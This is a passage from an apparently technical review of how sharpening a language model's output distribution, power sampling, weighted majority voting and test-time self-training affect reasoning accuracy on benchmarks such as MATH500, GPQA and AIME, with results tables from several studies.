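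Weaker searches for likely text did well on the easier problems. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, beam search, which keeps the few most likely partial answers at each step, scored 69.2%, and power sampling scored 65.8%. Both scores are close to the result of training on correctness, and neither method needs an answer key.

### Why the likeliest outputs are short

Every extra token multiplies a path's probability by a number below one. Suppose a correct solution has 500 tokens, each with probability 0.98, and the model gives a wrong guess immediately with probability 0.01. The solution's probability is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the guess is about 244 times as likely as the solution. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the guess is about 3.5 billion times as likely as the solution.

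The base model in this example still answers correctly 99% of the time if the remaining 0.99 of its probability is spread over about 24,000 such correct solutions. Under the power target, accuracy falls to 96% at α = 1.25, 29% at α = 2 and less than 0.001% at α = 4. The wrong guess takes more than half of the probability once α passes about 1.84. For solutions of 1,000 tokens, that threshold is only about 1.3, so less sharpening is needed for the guess to dominate when the reasoning is longer.

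The 4-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern. The table shows averages across the three hard benchmarks, in per cent, at the end of training except where noted.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.2 | 35.6 |
| Correctness | 29.9 | 50.4 |
| Likelihood, best checkpoint | 25.8 | 47.8 |
| Likelihood | 12.3 | 19.6 |
| Power target, α = 1.25 | 26.3 | 47.8 |
| Power target, α = 2 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
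| Power target, α = 4 | 16.6 | 25.9 |
| Correctness, reference with α = 1, β = 0.0001 | 32.4 | 53.3 |
| Correctness, reference with α = 1.25, β = 0.0001 | 31.5 | 51.1 |

Mild sharpening was stable. It used no answer key and achieved about half of the pass@1 gain from training on correctness and four fifths of the pass@16 gain. Sixteen attempts are too few to reveal the losses that other studies found at hundreds of attempts.

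Some of these gains may come only from shorter answers. Training capped this model's answers at 4,096 tokens. If the tests had the same cap, a model that learned to write less would finish more of its answers, which would raise the scores in both columns without any improvement in its reasoning.

Sharpening probably did not cause power sampling's poor results on these problems, mentioned in the previous case. In Mittal and colleagues' tests, power sampling averaged 19.6% at α = 4, against 22.2% for the base model. At α = 1 the sampler targets the base model's own distribution, so it should also have scored about 22%, but it scored 14.6%. Something else in the sampler was lowering accuracy, and raising α from 1 to 4 improved the score by five percentage points.

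### Taking length out of the objective

To test whether length causes the collapse, Mittal and colleagues made every training response equally long. The model kept generating past the token that normally ends an answer, and the objective counted the likelihood of the whole response. At test time, they read each answer only up to the first end token. After likelihood training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.0% on MATH500, compared with 19.6% without the fixed length. After training on the power target with α = 4, it scored 61.2%, compared with 19.8%.

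Length therefore explains most of the collapse, but holding it constant did not make likelihood a good objective. Qwen2.5-3B trained on likelihood at a fixed length gained less than two points over its base model, and its pass@16 fell from 87.5% to 79.6%. Training on correctness at the same fixed length gained 7.5 points. The fixed span also includes text after the answer, so a short answer followed by very predictable filler could still score well. The reported results cover only the two smaller models, and a usable model has to be able to end its responses without a fixed length.

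Averaging the log-probability over tokens is a simpler correction, and it reverses the ranking in the example above. The solution averages −0.02 per token, while the guess averages −2.3 if it has two tokens. But averaging can introduce the opposite bias. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that tokens have higher log-probabilities near the end of a response than near the beginning, so longer responses get higher averages. If the 500-token solution continued with 500 tokens of repetition, each with probability 0.999, its average would rise from −0.020 to −0.011.

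A large enough reward for correctness can also override the preference for short text. If the reward is 1, a correct path's log-weight in the optimum for the sharpened reference rises by 1/β, which is 100 at β = 0.01 and 10,000 at β = 0.0001. Suppose a correct solution's log-probability is 35 lower than that of a short wrong guess. Sharpening with α = 4 widens this gap to 140, so a gain of 10,000 closes it but a gain of 100 does not. With α = 2 the gap is 70, and either gain is enough. Qwen2.5-3B's results on MATH500 fit this arithmetic. With α = 4, the model's final score was 19.4% for β = 0.01 and 65.6% for β = 0.0001. With α = 2, the scores were 63.7% and 66.4%.

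These experiments are evidence against the idea that rewarding correctness only shifts probability toward text to which the model already assigns high probability. They don't show whether the reward can teach a model to solve problems that its base model couldn't solve even with many attempts. Testing that requires far more attempts per problem.

### Samplers as a search for likely text

Samplers with the same target avoid the collapse, and Talwar and colleagues argue that this is because they fail to reach the target. In Karan and Du's sampler, the exponent α should control how often the sampler accepts a less likely rewrite. But rewriting a block of text can change the log-probability by tens of units. With proposals at ordinary temperature, a rewrite whose log-probability is 20 lower has an acceptance chance of e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, at α = 1.5, and e⁻⁶⁰ at α = 4. The sampler almost never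 accepts such a rewrite at either exponent, so it keeps moving toward more likely text.

Ji and colleagues' look-ahead method has a related weakness. The trial continuations differ so much in probability that the most likely one determines nearly the whole average. The method therefore selects the block with the most likely continuation, and α again has little effect on the choice.

A third sampler, Power-SMC, uses sequential Monte Carlo to generate many answers in parallel. It weights each answer by its fit to the power distribution and periodically replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 answers at α = 4. Within 64 tokens, the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was about eight, and all the final answers descended from six distinct beginnings. In a separate test on one problem, the outputs had nearly the same log-probabilities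 at α = 1.5, 2 and 4.

If these samplers are in effect searching for likely text, a plain search should perform as well. The simplest, Best-of-N, draws several low-temperature answers and keeps the one with the highest total or average log-probability. A version with pruning generates 16 answers at once and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models toward the power distribution itself, with a method they call Power-RLOO. It minimizes the average, over the model's own outputs, of

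log q(y) − α log p(y).

The training loss equals KL(q‖power distribution) minus a constant, so it shows whether the model is getting closer to the target. The model generates at temperature 1/α from the start. This already sharpens individual tokens, so training only has to add the effect of later tokens. The exponent α rises in stages from 1.5 to 4, with 200 steps at each stage.

Each cell gives accuracy on MATH500, then GPQA, in per cent, at α = 4.

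| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
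| Best-of-N with pruning | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, pruning comes within a point of Power-SMC for all three models, which supports the view that Power-SMC works as a search. On GPQA, pruning does worse than Power-SMC, but Power-SMC hardly differs from low temperature there, so pruning has little gain to reproduce. The Best-of-N results for Qwen2.5-7B show length bias, since choosing by total log-probability scores 4.6 points lower on MATH500 than choosing by average log-probability.

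Power-RLOO has the best scores of any method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It beats low temperature on GPQA by about six points, or roughly 12 of 198 questions, but all the training runs used a single random seed. On Phi-3.5-mini, it trails Power-SMC by three points on MATH500. Talwar and colleagues conclude that a faithful approximation helps only when the base model is already good at the task.

Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, drifted into very short answers when trained with Power-RLOO, and the training never converged. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning protects a model by establishing how long answers should be. But instruction tuning is not enough on its own, since Mittal and colleagues' two smaller models were both instruction-tuned and both collapsed when trained toward the power target at α = 4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's larger size and low-temperature start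 may also have helped it avoid collapse.

On MATH500, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward a sharpening exponent of α = 1.5 raised pass@k at large k, but pass@k fell progressively as the exponent increased further. Talwar and colleagues attribute the initial rise to reasoning paths that the base model has but rarely samples.

The running example suggests a simpler mechanism. Mild sharpening raises the total probability of correct answers, and therefore pass@k, because the rare mistakes lose probability first. Strong sharpening lowers both because probability concentrates on the common mistake.

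### A gain after training on correctness

Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, report much better results from training toward the power distribution. Several of them had also developed Power-SMC, and their method, on-policy power distillation, puts that sampler inside the training loop:

1. The model in training writes 16 answers to a problem at temperature 1/4, in blocks of 64 tokens.
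2. A frozen teacher, usually a copy of the original model, scores each block. The sampler uses these scores to drop some partial answers and copy others.
3. The update raises the probability of the model's own answers, giving more weight to those that the power distribution favours.
4. An optional anchor term keeps each next-token distribution close to the teacher's at low temperature.

Training used 300 steps with two problems per step, mostly school arithmetic questions from GSM8K without their answers. On 250 MATH500 problems, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one low-temperature answer and 79.2% with the 16-answer sampler. After training, the model scored 78.4% with a single answer.

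Potraghloo and colleagues also measured how much training had sharpened the model's output distribution. At each position, they fitted a line relating the trained model's log-probabilities for likely tokens to the original model's. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and sampling the original model at temperature 1/4 would give a slope of 4. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the slope was 2.02 without the anchor and 1.19 with the strongest anchor. Training with the anchor alone, which is ordinary distillation, gave 1.14.

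The slope was 2.02 on text that the trained model wrote but only 1.21 on text by the original model, so training changed the model's predictions mainly on its own answers. The slope also describes single tokens, so it cannot show whether the model matches a power distribution over whole answers. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, next-token distributions were already too concentrated for the slope to distinguish between methods.

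The most surprising gain was on deepseek-math-7b-rl, which had already been trained with RLVR. Sharpening its single-token distributions by lowering the temperature to 1/4 left MATH500 accuracy unchanged at 47.1%. Power distillation raised accuracy to 51.5%, a gain of 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 7.9. When the original and distilled models were both sampled at low temperature, the gain was 2.8 points and the interval included zero.

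A second test started from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that GRPO had raised from 50.3% to 64.0% on MATH500. Power distillation added another 9.3 points. Karan and Du's GRPO version of the same model scored 78.5%, so the starting point was weak, and more GRPO might also have produced some or all of the gain.

The anchor matters for models that are already sharp. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.3% on MATH500 before this training, 52.5% after training with the anchor, and 47.8% after training without it.

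### What might reconcile the findings

The clearest difference is in the treatment of length. Potraghloo and colleagues noticed that the sampler favours answers that stop early, because a finished answer keeps its weight while unfinished answers keep losing theirs. They therefore reduce each finished answer's weight by the average loss per token of the unfinished ones. In a test where the weights should have been neutral, the uncorrected weights favoured answers 26 tokens shorter than average, and the correction reduced this gap to almost zero. The power distribution itself favours short answers, so the correction makes the method work partly by moving it away from its stated target.

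The successful methods also stop well short of full sharpening. A slope of 2 is well below 4, and Mittal and colleagues' model was stable at α = 1.25. Tomihari and Sato limit the sharpening by fine-tuning the base model on a fixed set of answers to 500 MATH problems, collected from Karan and Du's sampler. Because the sampler had not reached the short, degenerate answers, training on this set did not push the model toward them. Their theory also assumes that all answers have the same length, and their experiments average log-probabilities over tokens.

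The choice of baseline also differs. Power distillation raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 23 points at ordinary temperature, but lowering the original model's temperature gives 20 of those points without training. The next table compares MATH500 accuracy at low temperature before and after training.

| Model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Power-RLOO | 63.1 | collapsed |
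| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Power-RLOO | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Power-RLOO | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fine-tuning on sampler output | 68.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Power distillation | 70.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Power distillation | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Power distillation | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | Power distillation | 47.1 | 49.9 |

Apart from the collapse, most gains are between two and four points, and Potraghloo and colleagues put the standard error of their comparisons at about three points. The disagreement over whether the power distribution is worth targeting is therefore mostly about a small effect. The exception is the 8.4-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Potraghloo and colleagues note that this model improves under many training signals, including rewards unrelated to correctness.

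Some findings also agree on why the samplers work. Potraghloo and colleagues graded every answer that survived to the end of sampling, and found that the total weight on correct answers was within half a percentage point of the share of answers that were correct. The teacher's probabilities therefore did not help rank finished answers, and all of the gain came from discarding partial ones, which fits the success of pruning on MATH500.

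Tomihari and Sato, however, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 68.3% to 75.6% by generating four low-temperature answers and picking the one with the highest average log-probability. Their four answers were independent, whereas the sampler's surviving answers had already been selected repeatedly and often shared a beginning, so a final ranking had less room to improve the result.

Comparisons with training on correctness have so far given conflicting results. Potraghloo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and with power distillation, using 9,600 sampled answers for each. Power distillation scored higher on MATH500, 78.3% to 74.5%. Both scores were measured at ordinary temperature, and the base model already reaches 78.5% at low temperature, so they may mostly reflect how much each method sharpened the model's output distribution.

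The amount of training differs too. Mittal and colleagues' runs sampled 128,000 answers for each smaller model and 512,000 for the larger one. In the short GRPO run, 39% of the groups had identical rewards and gave the model no training signal, while power distillation could learn from every problem. Sharpening may therefore do better than correctness training early on and worse as training continues. Mittal and colleagues' fixed-length runs support the claim that it does worse later. Even with the advantage of short answers removed, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.2% on MATH500 when trained on the power target with α = 4, compared with 65.8% when trained on correctness. Potraghloo and colleagues did not test power distillation, which lets answers vary in length, over a run that long.

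## Voting over sharpened samples

Without a verifier, a common way to improve on a single answer is to sample several reasoning paths and take a majority vote. The vote depends on the answer margin, which is the correct answer's lead in probability over its strongest rival. Sharpening can shrink this margin even when it makes each sampled path more likely to be correct.

In the running example, this happens at α = 1.7. The total probability of the correct paths rises from 0.45 to 0.47, but that of the common wrong path rises from 0.30 to 0.49. A single draw is now slightly more likely to be correct, yet a vote over many draws returns B instead of A.

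The power distribution raises or lowers the probability of each reasoning path separately, whereas a vote adds up all the paths that reach the same answer. Several moderately likely correct paths can therefore win a vote together but lose to a single, more likely wrong path after sharpening. Yang, Sun and Ma call this coverage mismatch in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*.

### Eight samples per problem

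Yang and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on programming tasks (BigCodeBench), olympiad-level mathematics (LiveAoPSBench) and university physics (PHYSICS). They drew eight ordinary samples per problem and compared ways of counting the votes. Equal voting counts each sample once, while power weighting at α = 4 counts each sample in proportion to the cube of its probability p. Since samples already appear in proportion to p, weighting them by p³ imitates drawing from p⁴.

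Programs rarely match exactly, so for code they picked a representative program by comparing whole texts. The table gives scores in per cent, and its last column shows their proposed fix.

| | Single sample | Equal votes | Power weights | Capped rank weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
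| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weights scored below equal votes in seven of the nine settings and above them in the other two, both of which were programming tasks. In the worst case, power weights reduced the number of mathematics problems Nemotron solved from 170 to 78 out of 498.

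### One path with nearly all the weight

A sample twice as likely as each of the other seven gets eight times the weight of each, so it outvotes all seven together. Complete solutions usually differ in probability by far more than a factor of two. If two samples differ by 10 in log-probability, the more likely one gets e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times the weight of the other. The weighted vote therefore mostly returns the answer of the most likely sample.

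The averages Yang and colleagues report for one representative setting fit this reading exactly. The correct mass rose from 0.433 to 0.464, while the margin fell from 0.132 to −0.072. If one path held all the weight on every problem, the margin would be +1 where that path was right and −1 where it was wrong, so the average margin would be 0.464 − 0.536 = −0.072.

The correct mass of 0.464 also matches Ministral's score of 46.4% on LiveAoPSBench with power weights. On that benchmark, the likeliest of eight samples was right more often than an average sample (about 43%) but less often than the winner of an equal vote (50.2%). The experiment therefore shows that selecting one sample instead of voting loses accuracy. It is weaker evidence about how well a vote among eight fresh draws from the power distribution would do.

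Yang and colleagues prove that the two procedures agree as the number of samples grows, if no path's probability rises by more than some fixed factor. This factor can be enormous for long texts. Even with a factor of 100, their bound on the squared error for eight samples is about 1, which is uninformative because the squared error cannot exceed 1.

They also ran a direct check on 1,118 multi-step reasoning questions. In 99.55% of cases, voting over eight separate runs of Power-SMC gave the same answer as weighting the eight paths from one run. But those paths came from a sampler that had already favoured likely text, whereas the main experiment reweighted ordinary samples. The model also answered 91% of the questions correctly, so probably few votes were close.

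Nemotron's 15.7% on LiveAoPSBench is below its single-sample score of 21.5%, so choosing one of the eight samples at random would have done better. The same happened on PHYSICS, so for this model a high probability seems to have been a sign of a bad path.

Length is a plausible cause of Nemotron's losses. The weights use the total log-probability, which favours short text, so a response that ends before solving the problem can outweigh seven full solutions. But short responses from reasoning models are often good. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that wrong responses tend to be much longer than correct ones, and that most models did better with the shortest response than with the longest. In every setting in *DTS* (2025), choosing the shortest finished path beat choosing the one with the highest cumulative confidence. Length would therefore explain Nemotron's losses only if its shortest responses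 left out necessary work.

### How far one exponent moves each problem

The second cause that Yang and colleagues propose is dose mismatch, the uneven effect of one exponent across problems. For α close to 1, they show that

KL(power distribution‖p) ≈ (α − 1)² / 2 × Var(log p),

where the variance is over the base model's paths for that problem. The exact divergence grows at a rate of (α − 1) times the variance under the current power distribution, which is still close to the base model's when α is near 1. If the log-probabilities on one problem have a standard deviation of 10 and those on another have a standard deviation of 1, the same small increase in α moves the first distribution about 100 times as far.

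The formula overestimates the divergence when sharpening is strong. In the running example, the variance is 1.81. At α = 1.1 the formula gives 0.0090 and the exact divergence is 0.0082, but at α = 4 the formula gives 8.1 and the exact value is 0.64. The variance shrinks as probability concentrates, so each further increase in α changes the distribution less.

The average margin suggests that at α = 4 nearly all the weight had already gone to one answer on almost every problem, so it may matter little in this experiment that the same exponent sharpens some problems more than others. The formula is more useful for explaining why a milder exponent can barely affect one problem but put nearly all the weight on a single answer in another.

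### Ranks in place of probabilities

The repair replaces each sample's probability with its rank among the eight. Let u be the share of samples that are no more likely than the sample in question, so that u runs from 1/8 to 1. The weight is proportional to

exp(1 − (1 − min(u/0.75, 1))²),

with a lower limit of 0.75 after rescaling to an average of 1. Ranks put every problem on the same scale, which addresses dose. Above u = 0.75 the weight stops rising, so the likeliest path cannot dominate.

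The eight weights, ordered from the least likely sample to the most likely, are about 0.75, 0.75, 0.90, 1.03, 1.12, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.15, so the votes are nearly equal. When samples vote for exact answers, two votes can never beat three, and three can beat four only if the three are the most likely samples and the four are the least likely. Otherwise, the weights only break ties.

As expected, the results are close to those of equal voting. The repair scored higher in five settings, the same in one and lower in three, with changes between −1.0 and +1.5 points. The average correct mass (0.439) and margin (0.133) were also almost the same as without weighting. The abstract's claim that the method outperforms standard multi-sample inference is too strong. The method reliably avoids the damage from power weights, mostly by using very little of the information in the probabilities.

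Stronger weighting may work better with more samples. For Ministral on BigCodeBench, the best coefficient in the exponent rose from 0.25 with four samples to 2 with 32, although Yang and colleagues chose these values using scores on the same benchmark.

### Votes among sharpened samples

Other experiments vote over samples from methods that target the power distribution. Zenn and Geiping found that this mostly improved accuracy over ordinary self-consistency on MATH500, but mostly reduced it on GPQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. MATH500 was the only benchmark where they had linked likelihood to correctness within a problem. With low-temperature samples, weighting votes by probability often did worse than counting them equally.

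*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to the 32 paths that Power-SMC produces at α = 2. Power-SMC normally returns one path, drawn according to its weight. The new method instead merges identical paths, groups equivalent answers and returns the answer that the most distinct paths support. Voting matched or beat the weighted draw in 28 of 30 comparisons.

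They also changed the step that discards partial answers so that it kept more of the unlikely ones. In 13 of 15 settings, the final group then contained at least one correct path more often. With both changes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 77.0% to 81.4%.

A vote over sharpened samples can beat a single sharpened sample even if sharpening does not help the vote. For Qwen3-4B on MATH500, the full method of sharpening and voting scored 81.8%, while one ordinary sample from the model scored 82.0%. On GPQA, the scores were 40.4% and 39.9%. In both cases, voting roughly recovered the accuracy that the sharpened sampler had lost. A direct test of whether sharpening helps the vote would compare the full method with a vote over 32 ordinary samples.

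### Sharpening answers instead of paths

The order of operations can also change in the target itself. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, split each output into its reasoning z and its final answer a, and first add up the probability of each answer over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

m(a) = Σ p(z) p(a | z)

They apply the exponent only after this step, so the target is proportional to m(a)^α. In the running example with α = 4, this raises the probability of answer A from 0.45 to 0.84, whereas sharpening the paths lowers it to 0.21. Sharpening m(a) never changes the ranking of the answers. As α grows, the target approaches the result of a majority vote with unlimited samples. It therefore shares a vote's weakness of favoring a wrong answer even more when that answer is already the most probable.

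Summing over all possible reasoning is infeasible, but it can be avoided when the exponent is a whole number K, because m(a)^K equals the average of p(a | z₁) × … × p(a | z_K) over K independent samples of reasoning. The decoder writes K pieces of reasoning in parallel and then a single shared answer, choosing each answer token in proportion to the product of that token's probabilities after each piece of reasoning. If token X has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 after two pieces, and token Y has 0.1 and 0.6, the products are 0.36 and 0.06, so the decoder picks X 86% of the time. An earlier method, *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025), averages raw token scores across pieces of reasoning, which combines them similarly but without the extra sharpening.

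This product can let one piece of reasoning outweigh several, just as power weights do. Suppose three pieces of reasoning give A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01, while a fourth gives A only one in a billion and B nearly 1. A's average probability is 0.74, but the product makes B about a thousand times as likely as A. The method can reduce this risk by using several groups of reasoning and giving more weight to groups that predict the answer so far.

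The table compares accuracy, in per cent, under a limit of 8,192 tokens. Marginal sharpening used eight groups of four pieces of reasoning, and the majority vote used 32 samples.

| | Single sample | Power sampling | Majority vote | Marginal sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B | 80.6 | 76.2 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 84.5 | too slow | 93.2 | 92.8 |
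| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-1.7B | 22.7 | 23.4 | 22.9 | 26.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 29.6 | too slow | 30.9 | 34.9 |

On mathematics, marginal sharpening scores far higher than power sampling but slightly lower than a plain vote. The appendix gives a lower figure for power sampling with Qwen3-4B, 64.8%, which would widen marginal sharpening's lead over it. On programming, marginal sharpening beats the vote by about four points, but the vote is a weak baseline there because equivalent programs are rarely identical. Grouping programs by their outputs on test inputs, as Ahmadi and colleagues do, would be a stronger baseline. Marginal sharpening is also much faster than power sampling. With Qwen3-4B, it takes three minutes per programming problem, compared with 115 for power sampling.

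Some of the gain over a single sample probably comes from having more chances to finish an answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 29.2% on MATH-500 with one sample, compared with 52.2% for marginal sharpening and 54.2% for the vote. Its single-sample score was ten points below that of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests that it often ran out of tokens.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* whether sharpening the reasoning as well would help. Their method uses one exponent for the reasoning and another for the summed answers. It had the highest average score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, ahead of both Power-SMC and marginal sharpening. However, they adjusted its exponents to suit the model and benchmark, while marginal sharpening used an exponent of 4 throughout.

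The reasoning exponents were small, between 1.001 and 1.25, while the answer exponents ranged from 1.5 to 8. The dose formula may explain why the reasoning exponents were so small. If the log-probabilities of long reasoning have a standard deviation of 100, an exponent of 1.005 already produces a divergence of about 0.125.

With Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems, sharpening only the answers gave an expected accuracy of 76.9%, and sharpening both the reasoning and the answers gave 74.6%. Sharpening only the reasoning raised the average accuracy of a candidate answer from 66.5% to 71.8%, but lowered the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 candidates from 82.8% to 78.3%. Dividing the reasoning samples into eight separate groups recovered most of that loss and brought expected accuracy back to 76.8%, no better than leaving the reasoning unsharpened.

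## Self-training on the majority answer

A majority vote needs no answer key, so it can also supply a reward for training. The model samples many answers to a problem, and the algorithm treats the most frequent one as correct and rewards every reasoning path that ends in it. Unlike voting at inference, this changes the model, and the updated model generates the answers for the next vote, so an error in the first vote can grow.

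### Training on test problems without their answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *TTRL* and called it test-time reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train a model on a benchmark's problems without the answers, then tested it on the same problems. At each step the model wrote 64 answers per problem for the vote, and the update used 32 of them.

Accuracy in mathematics rose sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. On GPQA, changes in accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points across six models.

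The trained models were also more accurate than the majority votes they were first trained on. On AMC competition problems, a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was over 20 percentage points more accurate than a 16-sample majority vote by the original model. The model could not have gained this much by learning to repeat the original majority answer to every problem, so training on some problems must have corrected its majority answers on others.

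The model probably learned, in part, to finish its answers. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 22.3% on the hardest. The gap should have been much larger if missing mathematical knowledge had caused most of its failures. Its answers on the easiest level averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on the easy problems, it scored 71.2% there, and its answers averaged 624 tokens.

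Zuo and colleagues also ask why training works when many votes are wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first majority votes were right on only 37% of AIME 2024 problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit", because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong majority still correctly gets zero reward. But this percentage overstates the quality of the training signal. If 17% of samples give a wrong majority answer, 5% give the correct answer, and the rest are spread over other wrong answers, then 78% of the rewards are correct. Yet the only rewarded answer is wrong, and the update makes every correct path less likely.

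### Where repeated voting leads

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues analyse the process one problem at a time. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the optimum of the penalized reward raises it to

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is the formula from the first section, with a majority vote replacing the verifier. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct.

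In two example problems, the most frequent answer has a probability of 0.4, one rival has 0.3, and the rest is spread over rare answers. The most frequent answer is correct on the first problem, and the rival is correct on the second. The table uses β = 1, so the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 per round.

| Round | Accuracy where the majority is right | Accuracy where the majority is wrong | Chance of a correct answer among eight samples where the majority is wrong |
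|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.300 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.178 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.831 | 0.084 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.931 | 0.035 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.013 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 4% |

Average accuracy over the two problems rises from 0.35 to 0.50, while average pass@8 falls from 0.96 to 0.52.

By the theorem, the probability of the first majority answer goes to 1 in the limit of this process, and the paths that reach it keep their original proportions. The limit is therefore the filtered target from the Lean case, except that the answer that won the first vote counts as correct.

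The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update raises its probability. The first assumption needs many samples to hold. Even with 64, the rival answer, with probability 0.3, wins the first vote about one time in six. The theorem also gives a convergence rate of e^(−1/β) per round, but this applies to rounds that reach their optimum, and real training takes one gradient step at a time. The two assumptions do not guarantee convergence to 1, since under both of them the probability could rise from 0.40 to 0.45, then 0.475, and so on toward 0.5.

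The penalty in this calculation measures distance from the previous round's model, so it slows the drift but doesn't stop it. A penalty tied to the original model would hold the majority answer's probability at 0.64 in the example, but at β = 0.001 it would make no visible difference.

He, Zuo and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards for a model's own confidence, such as high probability or low entropy, by writing each reward as a cross-entropy between two distributions. They conclude that all these methods sharpen the model's existing preferences, but the methods fail in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole path led to very short answers, and rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, as the case on likelihood training would suggest. Performance declined more slowly with the majority vote and with "self-certainty", which rewards next-token distributions that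 are far from uniform.

### Early gains and later collapse

To test the theory, He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding agreement worked as well as rewarding correct answers, or slightly better. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples only delayed the decline. With the most stable settings, it came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

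They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training strengthened the answer greedy decoding already produced, whether right or wrong. In two cases it changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in one case it changed a right answer to a wrong one. The effect on other problems was less predictable. When they trained on six problems whose highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right.

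The collapse can also be used to predict which models will gain from ordinary RLVR. The "model collapse step" is the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards still agree with the true ones. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, this step ranged from 14 to 195, and models that collapsed later gained more from training on correct answers. The test used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs. Checking whether rewards agree with the true ones requires the correct answers, so the test cannot work without an answer key, as it reportedly does. The sample of seven models is also small, and differences between the families could produce much of the correlation.

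### How correct answers disappear

The damage is hard to undo because, as the last column of the table above shows, the correct answer can stop appearing in the samples. Voting then can't select it, and updates can't reinforce it directly. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems to see when this happens. The "extinction window" is the early period in which the correct answer still competes with wrong answers.

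On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training. By the last third of training, it almost never won. Once the majority answer to a problem had changed from right to wrong, it rarely changed back.

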